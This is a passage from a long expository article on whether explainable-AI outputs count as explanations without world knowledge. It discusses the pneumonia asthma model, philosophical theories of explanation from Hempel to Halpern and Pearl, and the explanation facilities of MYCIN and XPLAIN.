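# Whether machine outputs can be explanations without knowledge of the world

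## The question, and the argument that machines cannot explain

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the results of computer systems understandable to people. Its methods produce graphs, rules, ordinary sentences and rankings of influential inputs, and researchers call most of these explanations. Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that they are. People who ask why something is the case usually want an answer that connects it to how the world works, but many systems contain only the records or definitions their builders supplied. These systems seem to lack world knowledge, meaning information about how things are and what causes what, beyond the material they received for their task.

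### The asthma rule

Writers on the subject often discuss a large project from the mid-1990s, in which several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. In machine learning, an algorithm uses past cases, the training data, to produce a trained model, which is a function that computes predictions for new cases. Nobody writes out the rule that leads from input to output. In this project the input values, called features, included age, heart rate and medical history. The outcome to predict, called the target or label, was death from pneumonia. Learning from training data that contain the right outcome for every case, as these did, is called supervised learning.

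One of the methods being tested produced if-then rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, according to one of these rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Physicians expect the opposite, but the rule matched the records because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their chances of survival were better than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had lowered their risk. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) points out that asthmatics would have lost priority for admission and more of them would probably have died.

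The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which are called black boxes because a person cannot follow the layers of weighted sums they compute from the features. On one dataset the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They knew ways to correct the asthma pattern, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

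Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, and 46 features for each. They fitted a model that a person can read, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. It computes a risk as a sum of separate terms:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + ten terms for pairs of features

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log odds, which the researchers call the risk score. The number b is a baseline, and each f is a curve fitted to the data during training. Since each of the 46 curves depends on a single feature, a doctor can plot it and see what that feature adds. A risk of 10 per cent corresponds to a score of about −2.2. The age curve adds roughly 0.35 at age 86, which would raise a patient's risk from 10 per cent to about 14. On the 4,352 patients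 held back for testing, the model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests, a black-box method.

The asthma term came out negative, as the old rule would suggest. It shows how much a history of asthma lowers the predicted risk, and a doctor who objects can set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. It does not show why asthmatics in the records died less often. None of the 46 features records treatment, so the model could not represent the intensive care that the researchers give as the reason. Caruana and colleagues say that a model of the same type for hospital readmission "is not causal", and they leave the underlying causes for human experts to infer.

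People who knew how hospitals handle asthma supplied the reason. The 2015 paper presents it as a fact but reports no test of it, and later accounts differ in confidence. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) attributed the lower risk, without qualification, to more aggressive treatment, but its 2018 version added "presumably". *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) calls this explanation "likely", and *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) says only that it "could be" so. In his lecture slides, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Early care and aggressive treatment are different causes, but the asthma term would look the same under either. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* predicts that if the model were retrained with a feature for treatment, asthma by itself would probably raise the risk, but someone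 would first have to think of treatment and find the data.

Other curves in the model raise the same difficulty, with no agreed answer. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, receive earlier or more aggressive care, but they call for further investigation. A later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the neural network of the 1990s had probably picked up similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which no one noticed at the time. The predicted risk also jumps at ages 67 and 86. The researchers suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, through its effects on activity and health insurance. They wonder whether the second occurs because doctors treat the very old differently, or whether it is an accident of the fitting.

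### Explaining the model and explaining the world

In philosophy, the explanandum is what needs explaining, and the explanans is what someone offers to explain it. The asthma case contains two explananda, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose a doctor asks why the model gave a certain patient a low score. The answer is that the patient has a history of asthma and the model's asthma term is negative. This is an explanation of the model, an answer to why a system produced a given output. Now suppose the doctor asks why asthmatics with pneumonia died less often. The answer is the care they received. This is an explanation of the world, an answer to why something the system predicts or describes is true. If somebody had invented all the hospital records, the first explanation would be just as good, but the second would be worthless.

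Explanations of a model and explanations of the world also fail in different ways. An explanation of the model is faithful if it matches how the system produced the output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a hypothetical example of an unfaithful one, in which a black box uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a second, simpler model built to imitate the black box might use race and still reproduce most of the predictions. It would then yield the statement that the system predicts an arrest because the person is black, although the black box never used race. Rudin would call such outputs "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. An explanation of the world fails if it is false about hospitals or prisoners, however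 well it fits the model.

Researchers disagree about what explainable AI should explain. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, distinguish a narrow view, on which the field explains the AI system itself, from a broad one, on which it may also reveal the real-world reasons for a model's success. They quote Rudin for the narrow view, who remarks that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. They quote Lipton for the broad view, who writes that an interpretation can be informative without revealing a model's inner workings, and that the real aim may be to explore the structure of the data. Their contrast is a little sharper than the originals support, because Rudin is reporting a usage she considers misleading and Lipton names exploring the data as one purpose among several.

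Still, in practice one aim can be met without the other. Boge and Mosig describe particle physicists who statistically removed certain physical information from a neural network's data and found that its performance collapsed. This showed what information the network had been using, but not how it computed with it. They also discuss AlphaFold2, DeepMind's network for predicting protein structure. It mastered a prediction task that had been open for half a century, but did not supply the mechanism by which proteins fold. On their account, the output of an explanation method yields a hypothesis about the world only when combined with background knowledge, and the hypothesis then needs testing.

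How much the difference matters depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) says in his slides that the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer needs to know only what happens to asthmatics under the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic has to know what would happen without that care.

### The argument in three lines

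The case for saying that machines do not explain can be put like this:

1. An explanation needs knowledge of the world.
2. A trained system has only its data, and a rule system or proof checker has only its rules and definitions.
3. So the outputs of such systems are not explanations.

The conclusion has supporters. Boge and Mosig name Páez, Krishnan and Buijsman as critics who find the word "explanation" largely misplaced in explainable AI, because the outputs are nothing like the claims that make up an explanation in philosophy. In slides on the same work, Boge and Mosig quote Páez as calling the two "incommensurable". This objection is partly about form, since a column of numbers is not a claim, so it does not depend only on what machines know. Boge and Mosig count Räz, Baron, and Watson and Floridi among the more optimistic writers.

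The argument depends heavily on what "needs" means in its premise about explanation. The word can express at least three requirements, each with its own support in the philosophy of explanation.

**The content requirement** is that an explanation must state or rely on true information about the world. The asthma term alone does not meet this requirement as an answer to why asthmatics survived. The sentence "hospitals gave them intensive care" does if it is true, no matter who wrote it, so even a printed leaflet could meet the requirement.

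**The explainer requirement** is the claim that whoever gives an explanation must know or understand what it says. A physician who tells a colleague about intensive care meets this requirement, but a program that prints the same words meets it only if it understands them. A physician who knows the full explanation but tells the patient only that asthma lowers the risk meets this requirement and fails the other one.

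**The recipient requirement** is the claim that an explanation must fit what its recipient already knows. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) illustrates it with a 1983 BBC interview in which a reporter asked the physicist Richard Feynman why magnets repel each other. Feynman replied that a proper answer depended on the reporter's background, and that any answer could raise more questions. A lung specialist might look at the falling asthma term and think of intensive care at once, but most patients would need somebody to tell them about the connection.

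What a critic must show about machines depends on which of these requirements the critic adopts. Under the content requirement, the critic must show that the output neither contains nor relies on true information about the world. Under the explainer requirement, the critic must show that the system does not understand its output, even if the output is entirely true. Under the recipient requirement, a machine's ignorance matters only if it keeps the output from fitting the person who asked. The critic must also specify what is being explained, because knowledge of hospitals bears much more directly on why asthmatics survived than on why a formula returned a low number.

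The premise about machines is a factual claim that may be true of some systems and false of others. It fits the pneumonia model well, because one can read the list of features and see that treatment is missing. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that an algorithm that explains a model after training can use only the features, the labels and the model's association between input and output. If smoking causes a disease and the data record age and blood pressure but not smoking, the algorithm may point to age and cannot express the true cause. Lipton's example in the 2018 article is an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. It may classify anything orange as a basketball and still score well on test images from the same collection.

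Other systems fit the premise less well. Rudin notes that designers can build knowledge of a subject into the form of a model, for example by forcing a prediction to rise with a certain feature or to respect physical constraints. Even in the 1990s project, medical experts divided age into ten clinically meaningful ranges before anyone fitted the logistic regression. Boge and Mosig cite evidence that AlphaFold2 learned part of the physics of protein structure during training, though nobody had set it that task. Language models, which are trained on enormous quantities of human writing, may be the most important exception. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) describes giving GPT-4 a graph from the pneumonia model and asking it to find surprising patterns. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model's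 task includes listing the relationships in a clinical model that depart from standard medical knowledge.

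## What theories of explanation require

The argument that machines cannot explain begins with a claim about what explanations require. Philosophers have proposed several theories of explanation, all of which require something beyond the fact to be explained, such as laws, causes or a link to what the questioner already believes. Philosophers disagree about which of these matter and whether anyone has to know them.

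### Laws and accepted statistics

Much of the later debate responds to one philosopher, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* makes clear. Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, a book of 1965, treated an explanation as an argument that has the explanandum as its conclusion. He begins with something John Dewey noticed while washing dishes. Dewey had put hot glasses upside down on a plate, and soap bubbles came out from under their rims, stopped growing and then shrank back. The glasses had trapped cool air, which expanded as the glass warmed it and contracted when everything cooled. Hempel gives such explanations this form:

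C₁, …, Cₖ (particular facts, such as the hot glasses and the soapy puddle on the plate)

L₁, …, Lᵣ (general laws, such as the gas laws)

Therefore E (the bubbles grew and then receded)

Hempel calls this a deductive-nomological explanation, "nomological" meaning that it relies on laws. E, the statement being explained, must follow logically from the premises, and the deduction must fail without the laws. Without the gas laws, the warming of the air would just be something that happened before the bubbles grew.

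A true generalization is not always a law. Hempel's example is "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald". Together with the fact that Harry Smith is on the board, this entails that Smith is bald, but it does not explain why. It also gives no reason to think that another man would be bald if he joined. The gas laws, by contrast, do support the claim that the oxygen in a cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it at constant pressure. Hempel adds that a law is more than a summary of a finite set of data. The asthma rule from the pneumonia project therefore explains nothing if it only sums up the hospital records. As a general claim about asthmatics, it would hold only while hospitals kept sending them straight to intensive care.

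In this model, the premises of an explanation contain the knowledge of the world. Hempel calls an explanation true when its premises are true, whether or not anyone knows or believes them.

True laws are still not enough, because a deduction can run in the wrong direction. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) uses the familiar example of a flagpole. Given the position of the sun, one can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow. But it would be odd to say that the shadow explains the pole's height.

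Hempel knew that many explanations do not fit the deductive form at all. Suppose someone asks why John Jones recovered from a streptococcus infection and learns that he received penicillin. Penicillin does not cure every such infection, so no law guarantees the recovery. It only makes recovery very probable:

p(R, S·P) is close to 1

Jones had S and received P

[makes practically certain] Jones recovered

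Here S is a severe streptococcal infection, P is treatment with large doses of penicillin, R is recovery, and p(R, S·P) is the probability of R among cases of S and P.

But suppose Jones had a strain of the bacteria that resists penicillin. Few patients with that strain recover after penicillin, so a second argument of the same form, with equally true premises, makes it practically certain that Jones did not recover. The same thing happens if Jones is in his eighties with a weak heart. Deductive explanations never conflict this way, since true premises cannot entail contradictory conclusions. With statistical arguments, people could have an explanation ready whether or not Jones recovered.

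Hempel's solution uses K, the set of all statements that science accepts at the time. An acceptable explanation must take its probability from the narrowest class to which K assigns the case, unless K implies that a wider class gives the same probability. If K includes Jones's age and his weak heart, the relevant probability is the one for octogenarians with weak hearts. An explanation can leave out details that don't affect the probability. For example, radon's half-life of 3.82 days explains why a sample of 10 milligrams shrank to about 2.5 in 7.64 days. The explanation can omit the temperature because accepted theory implies that it does not affect the decay. But if somebody had weighed the sample an hour before the end and found 2.7 milligrams, the half-life alone would no longer be an acceptable explanation.

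This rule, the requirement of maximal specificity, prevents two conflicting arguments from both being acceptable. Suppose one argument puts Jones in a class F where recovery has probability r₁, and the other puts him in a class H where failure to recover has probability r₂, with both numbers close to 1. According to K, he then belongs to both classes. If both arguments obeyed the rule, recovery among cases in both F and H would have probability r₁ and failure to recover would have probability r₂. This is impossible, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 and r₁ + r₂ is close to 2.

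So a statistical explanation is acceptable only relative to what science has found out. The asthma rule is an example. Once doctors know that a patient was in intensive care, and that intensive care changes the chance of survival, they can no longer explain his survival with the figure for asthmatics in general. But K is the knowledge of science as a whole, and neither a doctor who mentions the penicillin nor the person who asked needs to have all of it in mind.

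### Questions and states of belief

Two accounts published in 1980 brought in the background of the particular people who ask and answer. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and identifies a why-question by three things:

- the topic, which is the fact the question is about;
- the contrast class, which is a set of alternatives that includes the topic;
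- the relevance relation, which settles what sort of thing would count as a reason.

The answer to "Why did Adam eat the apple?" depends on which alternative the questioner has in mind. Eve's offer of an apple explains why he ate it and not the pear, but an explanation of why he didn't refuse it has to mention his motives. The answer to a why-question also depends on the relevance relation, which is the kind of explanation the questioner wants. If someone asks why blood circulates, the relevant answer is that the heart pumps it if they want a mechanism, or that it brings oxygen to the tissues if they want a function.

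For van Fraassen, an answer to a why-question has the form "this topic, in contrast to the alternatives, because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that the topic is true, the alternatives are false, A is true, and A is relevant in the required way. In his view, the word "because" adds no further claim.

In van Fraassen's theory, a question arises only if background knowledge, K, implies that the topic is true and the alternatives false, and does not rule out every relevant answer. People also use K to judge an answer, A. They can ask how probable A is given K, how strongly A favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes A irrelevant. To judge how strongly A favours the topic, they must set aside the knowledge that the topic is true. Van Fraassen admits that neither he nor other theorists can say much about which part of K should remain.

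He illustrates irrelevance with a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Once people know that Janet applied to the history department, her sex makes no further difference to the probability that she was rejected, even though "Janet is a woman" may have seemed to explain the rejection. Asthma could be irrelevant in the same way. If better care accounts for the whole difference in survival, a history of asthma would make no further difference to a patient's estimated chances once his care is known.

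Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation, so that almost anything can explain almost anything. If they are right, a column of numbers can explain a death to anyone whose question asks for one. Van Fraassen allows that even a witch's spell is relevant to a question about what led up to an event, but he relies on accepted theory to rule out the spell when people judge the answers. This defence works only if K, the accepted background knowledge, contains good science, so explanation still depends largely on knowledge of the world. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) criticizes the more general view that the truth of an explanation depends on a relevance relation and a contrast that context selects.

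The other account from 1980 is by Peter Gärdenfors, in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*. His central condition is that the explanans must raise the "belief value" of the explanandum, in a non-trivial way, relative to a given knowledge situation. Halpern and Pearl summarize the version in his 1988 book. For a person with beliefs Pr, a fact X explains φ if:

1. Pr(φ) = 1, so the person is certain of φ;
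2. 0 < Pr(X) < 1, so the person is unsure about X;
3. Pr⁻(φ | X) > Pr⁻(φ), where Pr⁻ describes beliefs in which φ is not yet certain.

The third condition needs Pr⁻ because nothing can raise a probability that is already 1. In Gärdenfors's example, Mr. Johansson has lung cancer. Suppose a friend didn't know that Johansson had worked in asbestos manufacturing and, before hearing of the illness, would have put his chance of having it at 1 in 100, or at 1 in 10 for a man who had worked with asbestos. To the friend, the job explains the illness. A colleague who knew about the job, but not that asbestos causes cancer, needs to hear about that connection instead.

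Van Fraassen does not require an explanation to raise the probability of what it explains. In one of his examples, ten of a thousand possible outcomes start out equally likely, at 0.099 each, and one of those ten is the actual outcome. An answer lowers its probability to 0.090 but leaves every other outcome, including the nine that had been just as likely, at about 0.001. The actual outcome now stands out clearly from the alternatives.

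The requirement that an explanation raise the probability of what it explains is also too weak. A falling barometer makes rain more probable, so under Gärdenfors's conditions it can explain the rain. Chajewska and Halpern (1997) showed in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* that if nobody is sure whether Johansson owned a dog, "He owned a dog and has lung cancer" counts as the best possible explanation of his lung cancer, because it makes the cancer certain. They concluded that explanations must be causal. Gärdenfors, in *An epistemic analysis of explanations and causal beliefs*, tried to define causal beliefs by comparing states of belief. He suggested that one way to get the order of cause and effect right is to keep all beliefs about what happened before the cause unchanged when constructing the hypothetical state.

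### Causes the recipient does not yet know

Halpern and Pearl keep Gärdenfors's idea that explanations depend on what someone believes, but they replace the rise in probability with causation. They use a causal model, a set of equations that say how some variables change when others are changed from outside. A context is a full set of values for the background variables, and together with the equations it settles everything that happens in the model. The recipient's knowledge is K, here the set of contexts that the recipient considers possible. For the moment, assume that the recipient knows the equations. A fact or combination of facts X = x then explains φ if it meets four conditions:

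- **EX1.** φ is true in every context in K. The recipient takes it as established that φ happened.
- **EX2.** In every context in K where X = x is true, X = x is a sufficient cause of φ.
- **EX3.** X is minimal, so no part of it would satisfy EX2 alone.
- **EX4.** X = x is false in at least one context in K and true in at least one other. The recipient does not know it yet but considers it possible.

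Roughly, X = x is a sufficient cause of φ if three conditions hold: both are true; changing X would make φ false, perhaps with some other variables held at chosen values; and, with those variables held at the same values, keeping X = x is enough to keep φ true.

A variant of one of their examples shows how the conditions work. A forest burns down if lightning strikes it or if two arsonists, Ada and Bill, each drop a lit match. A single match goes out. In fact there was no lightning and Ada and Bill both dropped matches, so Ada's match was a cause of the fire. Three people want to know why the forest burned, and they all know how such fires start.

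| Recipient | What the recipient considers possible | Does "Ada dropped a match" explain the fire? |
|---|---|---|
| A ranger who saw Bill drop a match | Both dropped matches; or only Bill did, and lightning struck | Yes |
| A journalist who saw nobody | Both dropped matches; or only one of them did, and lightning struck | No, it fails EX2 |
| A camper who saw Ada drop a match | Both dropped matches; or only Ada did, and lightning struck | No, it fails EX2 and EX4 |

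The ranger doesn't know that Ada dropped a match, and in the only possibility the ranger considers in which she did, it helped cause the fire, so Ada's match explains the fire to the ranger. The journalist has to allow for a case in which Ada dropped a match but lightning burned the forest, so the journalist needs to hear about both arsonists. The camper already knows about Ada and needs to hear about Bill. The fire also needed oxygen, but oxygen explains nothing to any of them because they all know it was there.

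The definition does not require an explanation to be true. "Lightning struck" also meets all four conditions for each of the three, although there was no lightning. Halpern and Pearl note that adding a truth requirement would be easy and would not significantly affect their discussion.

Many ordinary explanations meet the conditions only in part. If Victoria comes home with a tan, people usually accept a holiday in the Canary Islands as the explanation. But it might have been cloudy there, and she might have gone to a tanning salon. If the probability of sun on her holiday is 0.9, Halpern and Pearl call the holiday a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9. A falling barometer has no explanatory power for rain, because making the barometer rise would not stop the rain.

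In their general definition, the recipient may also be unsure of the equations. K then contains pairs of a model and a context, and an explanation consists of causal information and a fact. Someone who knows neither about Johansson's job nor that asbestos is dangerous needs both. A patient who looks at the asthma term lacks the causal information, while a lung specialist already has it.

Later work changed the details of the definition but still defined explanation relative to a recipient. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) uses a 2016 revision, in which an explanation must contain part of a cause and other facts may supply the rest. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives a more abstract definition that still depends on what an agent knows.

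### Explanation as a matter of fact

Other philosophers think that a theory of explanation should not refer to anyone's knowledge. In *Hempel's ambiguity* (1974), Coffa rejected Hempel's account of statistical explanation and called its dependence on knowledge "peculiar". Peter Railton argued in 1978 that a probabilistic explanation should describe the chance mechanism that produced an event. On his account, the explanation need not show that the event was to be expected, and it does not depend on what people know. Railton's model applies only where the probabilities measure real physical tendencies, as they plausibly do for radon. It is less clear that they do for Jones, because the high recovery rate comes from a mixture of patients and strains.

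In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Wesley Salmon contrasts Hempel's view that explanations are arguments with his own statistical-relevance model, in which an explanation cites factors that change the probability of an event, even if the event remains improbable. Salmon later turned to the physical processes and interactions through which causes produce their effects. On both of Salmon's accounts, an explanation consists of facts about the event and its surroundings, so if intensive care saved the asthmatics, it explained their survival before anyone thought of it.

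David Lewis wrote in 1986 that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history" (quoted by Halpern and Pearl). Taken literally, this standard is easy to meet, since someone who said only that hospitals treated asthmatics differently would have explained something about their survival.

On James Woodward's account, an explanation shows what the thing being explained depends on by describing how it would change if someone intervened on its causes. A doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic home needs this kind of information. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) argues that Woodward gives conversation only a small role in explanation. Once context has determined the contrast class, the quality of an explanation does not depend on who is talking to whom. The article objects that Woodward and his allies defend their account by citing the usefulness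 of causal information, but leave practical and conversational factors out of the theory itself.

The two camps can agree on all the facts about the forest fire. Lewis could say that Ada's match is part of the explanation for everyone, and that the ranger, the journalist and the camper differ only in what they still need to hear. For Halpern and Pearl, what counts as an explanation depends on what the listener still needs to hear. If a program tells the camper that Ada dropped a match, then on Lewis's view it has supplied a piece of the explanation, although a useless one, while on Halpern and Pearl's definition it has not explained the fire to the camper.

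### How people explain

None of these definitions describes how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller (2017) surveyed research on this in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he thought most people in AI were unaware of it. He highlights four findings.

People's explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened usually wants to know why P happened rather than Q, even if they don't mention Q. This often makes the question easier to answer. *Explainable AI* (Miller et al., 2017) cites a 1990 argument by the philosopher Peter Lipton that a person can completely explain the difference between two cases without knowing every cause of either. A system with limited knowledge might therefore be able to answer some contrastive questions. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) extends Halpern and Pearl's definition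 of explanation to such questions.

People also select what goes into an explanation. They almost never expect the complete cause of an event, and they pick one or two causes from a very large number, with predictable biases. Explanations are also social, because one person explains something to another, and what the explainer should say depends on both of them.

Finally, people want causes more than statistics. Miller reports that a statistical generalization does not satisfy them unless they also hear what causes it. Someone who learns that asthmatics with pneumonia rarely die will want to know why. This finding is about what satisfies people, so it does not refute Hempel's claim that statistics can explain. Some of Hempel's examples would also satisfy Miller's subjects. In one, crossing hybrid pea plants produces red flowers in roughly three of every four offspring, and the statistics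 come with an account of how the plants inherit their genes.

### Which theories support which requirement

The content requirement has the widest support. Hempel's deductive model requires true laws, while Salmon, Lewis and Woodward require causes or what the event depends on. Halpern and Pearl also require causes but treat truth as optional. Van Fraassen requires a true answer, judged by an accepted theory, though he thinks people who accept a theory need only believe that it fits what can be observed.

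Gärdenfors's account supports the content requirement least. His conditions mention neither truth nor causes, so a correlation in hospital records can be enough to explain an outcome. To someone who knows that asthmatics with pneumonia usually survive, "the patient had asthma" can explain why a patient survived. A critic who objects that trained models offer only correlations therefore has to reject this account, perhaps because it would also let a falling barometer explain a storm.

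Gärdenfors, van Fraassen, and Halpern and Pearl include the recipient requirement in their definitions of explanation, and Miller's survey suggests that people follow something like it in practice. Hempel's statistical model does not directly support the requirement, because the model refers to scientific knowledge, not to what the person asking knows. For Woodward, the questioner's interests only determine which contrast the explanation should address.

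None of these theories by itself requires an explainer to know about the world. Hempel's conditions concern premises, conclusions and accepted statements, so a printed page can satisfy them. Lewis describes explaining as providing information, which a leaflet can also do. Halpern and Pearl describe in detail what the recipient knows, but *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) notes that they do not discuss whether the explainer's beliefs are adequate or how those beliefs might differ from the recipient's.

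Van Fraassen and Miller come closer to requiring that the explainer understand the subject, but neither does so. Van Fraassen remarks that anyone who answers a question tacitly claims that the answer is good, and one may doubt that a program claims anything. But people can make this claim without understanding their answer, and the answer may still be good. On Miller's social view, the explainer has a reason to find out what the recipient knows, which is different from understanding the subject. A critic who wants to require understanding needs a further premise, such as that explaining is a speech act which only someone who understands the answer can perform.

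## Programs that know only rules and definitions

The premise that machines lack knowledge of the world is easiest to check in programs whose knowledge people wrote down as rules. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers built many such programs, called expert systems, by turning specialists' judgements into if-then statements. Anyone can read the statements and see what they leave out. Anyone can just as easily read the axioms and definitions behind a computer-checked proof, but in mathematics it is less obvious that anything is missing.

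### MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised physicians on which organism was causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. It started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, found the rules that could settle it, and asked the physician for the facts those rules needed. William Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, gives a simplified version of Rule 543, the steroids rule:

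If
- the infection is meningitis,
- only circumstantial evidence is available,
- the meningitis is bacterial, and
- the patient is receiving corticosteroids,

then there is evidence that the organism is *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

The numbers are certainty factors. In rules like this one, they combine a probability with a judgement of how important it is to consider the organism when choosing a treatment.

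A physician could type WHY whenever MYCIN asked for a fact. In one consultation, it asked whether the patient was a compromised host, someone with weakened defences against infection. MYCIN answered the first WHY with Rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. It answered the second with Rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. It answered the third with Rule 543 and the conditions it had already established. After the consultation, the physician could ask how MYCIN knew that the patient had not received corticosteroids. MYCIN cited Rule 395 and the number of the last question it had asked.

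These answers faithfully explain the model, because MYCIN did use those rules in that order. But they do not explain why steroids make these three organisms more likely. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. MYCIN's rules did not contain this reason, or even the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. MYCIN also could not give a medical reason for considering one hypothesis before another, because it tried competing rules in the order people had entered them.

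### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

These gaps became obvious when Clancey and his colleagues built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. They were surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of Clancey's 1983 article, discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. The rule doesn't mention that the drug settles in developing bones through a process called chelation, or that the child's permanent teeth turn black, which is the result people care about.

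Clancey found four kinds of justification behind MYCIN's rules:

| Kind of rule | What justifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The properties of a class | A gram-negative, anaerobic, rod-shaped organism may be *Bacteroides* (0.6) |
| Cause | A process that links condition and conclusion | The steroids rule and the tetracycline rule |
| World fact | Common knowledge about the world | A male patient is not pregnant |
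| Domain fact | Definitions used in medicine | If a patient swallows a drug that the gut absorbs poorly, the drug was not administered adequately |

In the last example, "adequately" means by definition that enough of the drug is present in the body. Clancey thinks that stating a rule is a reasonable way to explain it when the rule depends on a definition, a property or a world fact. Causal rules need much more explanation because they depend on an underlying disease process.

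The argument that machines cannot explain is therefore too broad even for MYCIN. The definition is a complete answer to why a poorly absorbed drug counts as inadequately administered, so a program that contains the definition has the information it needs to explain this. The argument is much stronger against the tetracycline rule. But MYCIN could not distinguish the two cases, because its rule language had no way to record what kind of link a rule expressed.

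Causal explanations also have to stop somewhere. An explanation could continue from chelation to the molecules involved and the theory of chemical bonding. Clancey suspects that most readers are satisfied once they hear about the teeth, because they already know that harmful side effects are a reason to withhold a drug. He wrote a program that restated the conditions in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For a rule about alcoholism and *Diplococcus* meningitis, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient susceptible to infection. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that the blood carries it from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

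When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians, like MYCIN, very often could not. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they consciously took. Clancey points out that these steps are generally the same for every patient, so an expert does not need to go through them each time. Anyone who says that MYCIN did not explain its advice because it could not justify its rules must say the same about many doctors, or find some other difference between them. Clancey's 1981 report mentions that an expert can break a rule in an unusual case by reasoning about its justification, but this distinguishes only the experts who know the justification from MYCIN.

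A justification can also be useful without being true. For a long time, medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this account, so it fails the content requirement, but Clancey still considers it a good memory aid.

Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) revised part of his diagnosis. He had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but now thought the label should have described them as the team's representations of what three doctors knew. He had regarded a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct, but now preferred to call it a design rationale, which should point out the previous model's shortcomings in light of how people had used it. He also thought he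 had neglected the way people work out an explanation together, as callers and experts do on radio talk shows. This changes the purpose of a justification, but a design rationale for the tetracycline rule would presumably still have to mention the drug's effect on teeth.

### Keeping a record of the reasons

The people who write a program usually know why its steps make sense, but they leave this knowledge out because the program runs without it. Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compares running such a program to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. His solution was to have a computer write the program and record the reasons for the program's steps as it did so.

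*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) applied this idea to the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. The drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a toxic dose is only slightly larger than a helpful one. Digitalis also increases automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm. Low potassium or high calcium in the blood also increases automaticity, so patients with either should get less digitalis.

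XPLAIN produced a new version of much of the Advisor as follows:

1. The domain model supplies facts about causes. For example, it links low potassium to increased automaticity, and increased automaticity to ventricular fibrillation. It contains no advice on what to do.
2. The domain principles supply general methods. One of them covers any finding that can cause the same dangerous change as too much of a drug. The method is to check for the finding and reduce the dose if the patient has it.
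3. The writer, an automatic programmer, starts with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals. When it gets to the goal of anticipating toxicity, it searches the domain model for findings that fit the principle. It finds low potassium and high calcium, and creates a separate check for each. It continues until only basic operations such as addition are left.
4. The refinement structure is the record that the writer leaves behind. It shows which goals and principles each part of the program came from, and which causal facts the writer used.

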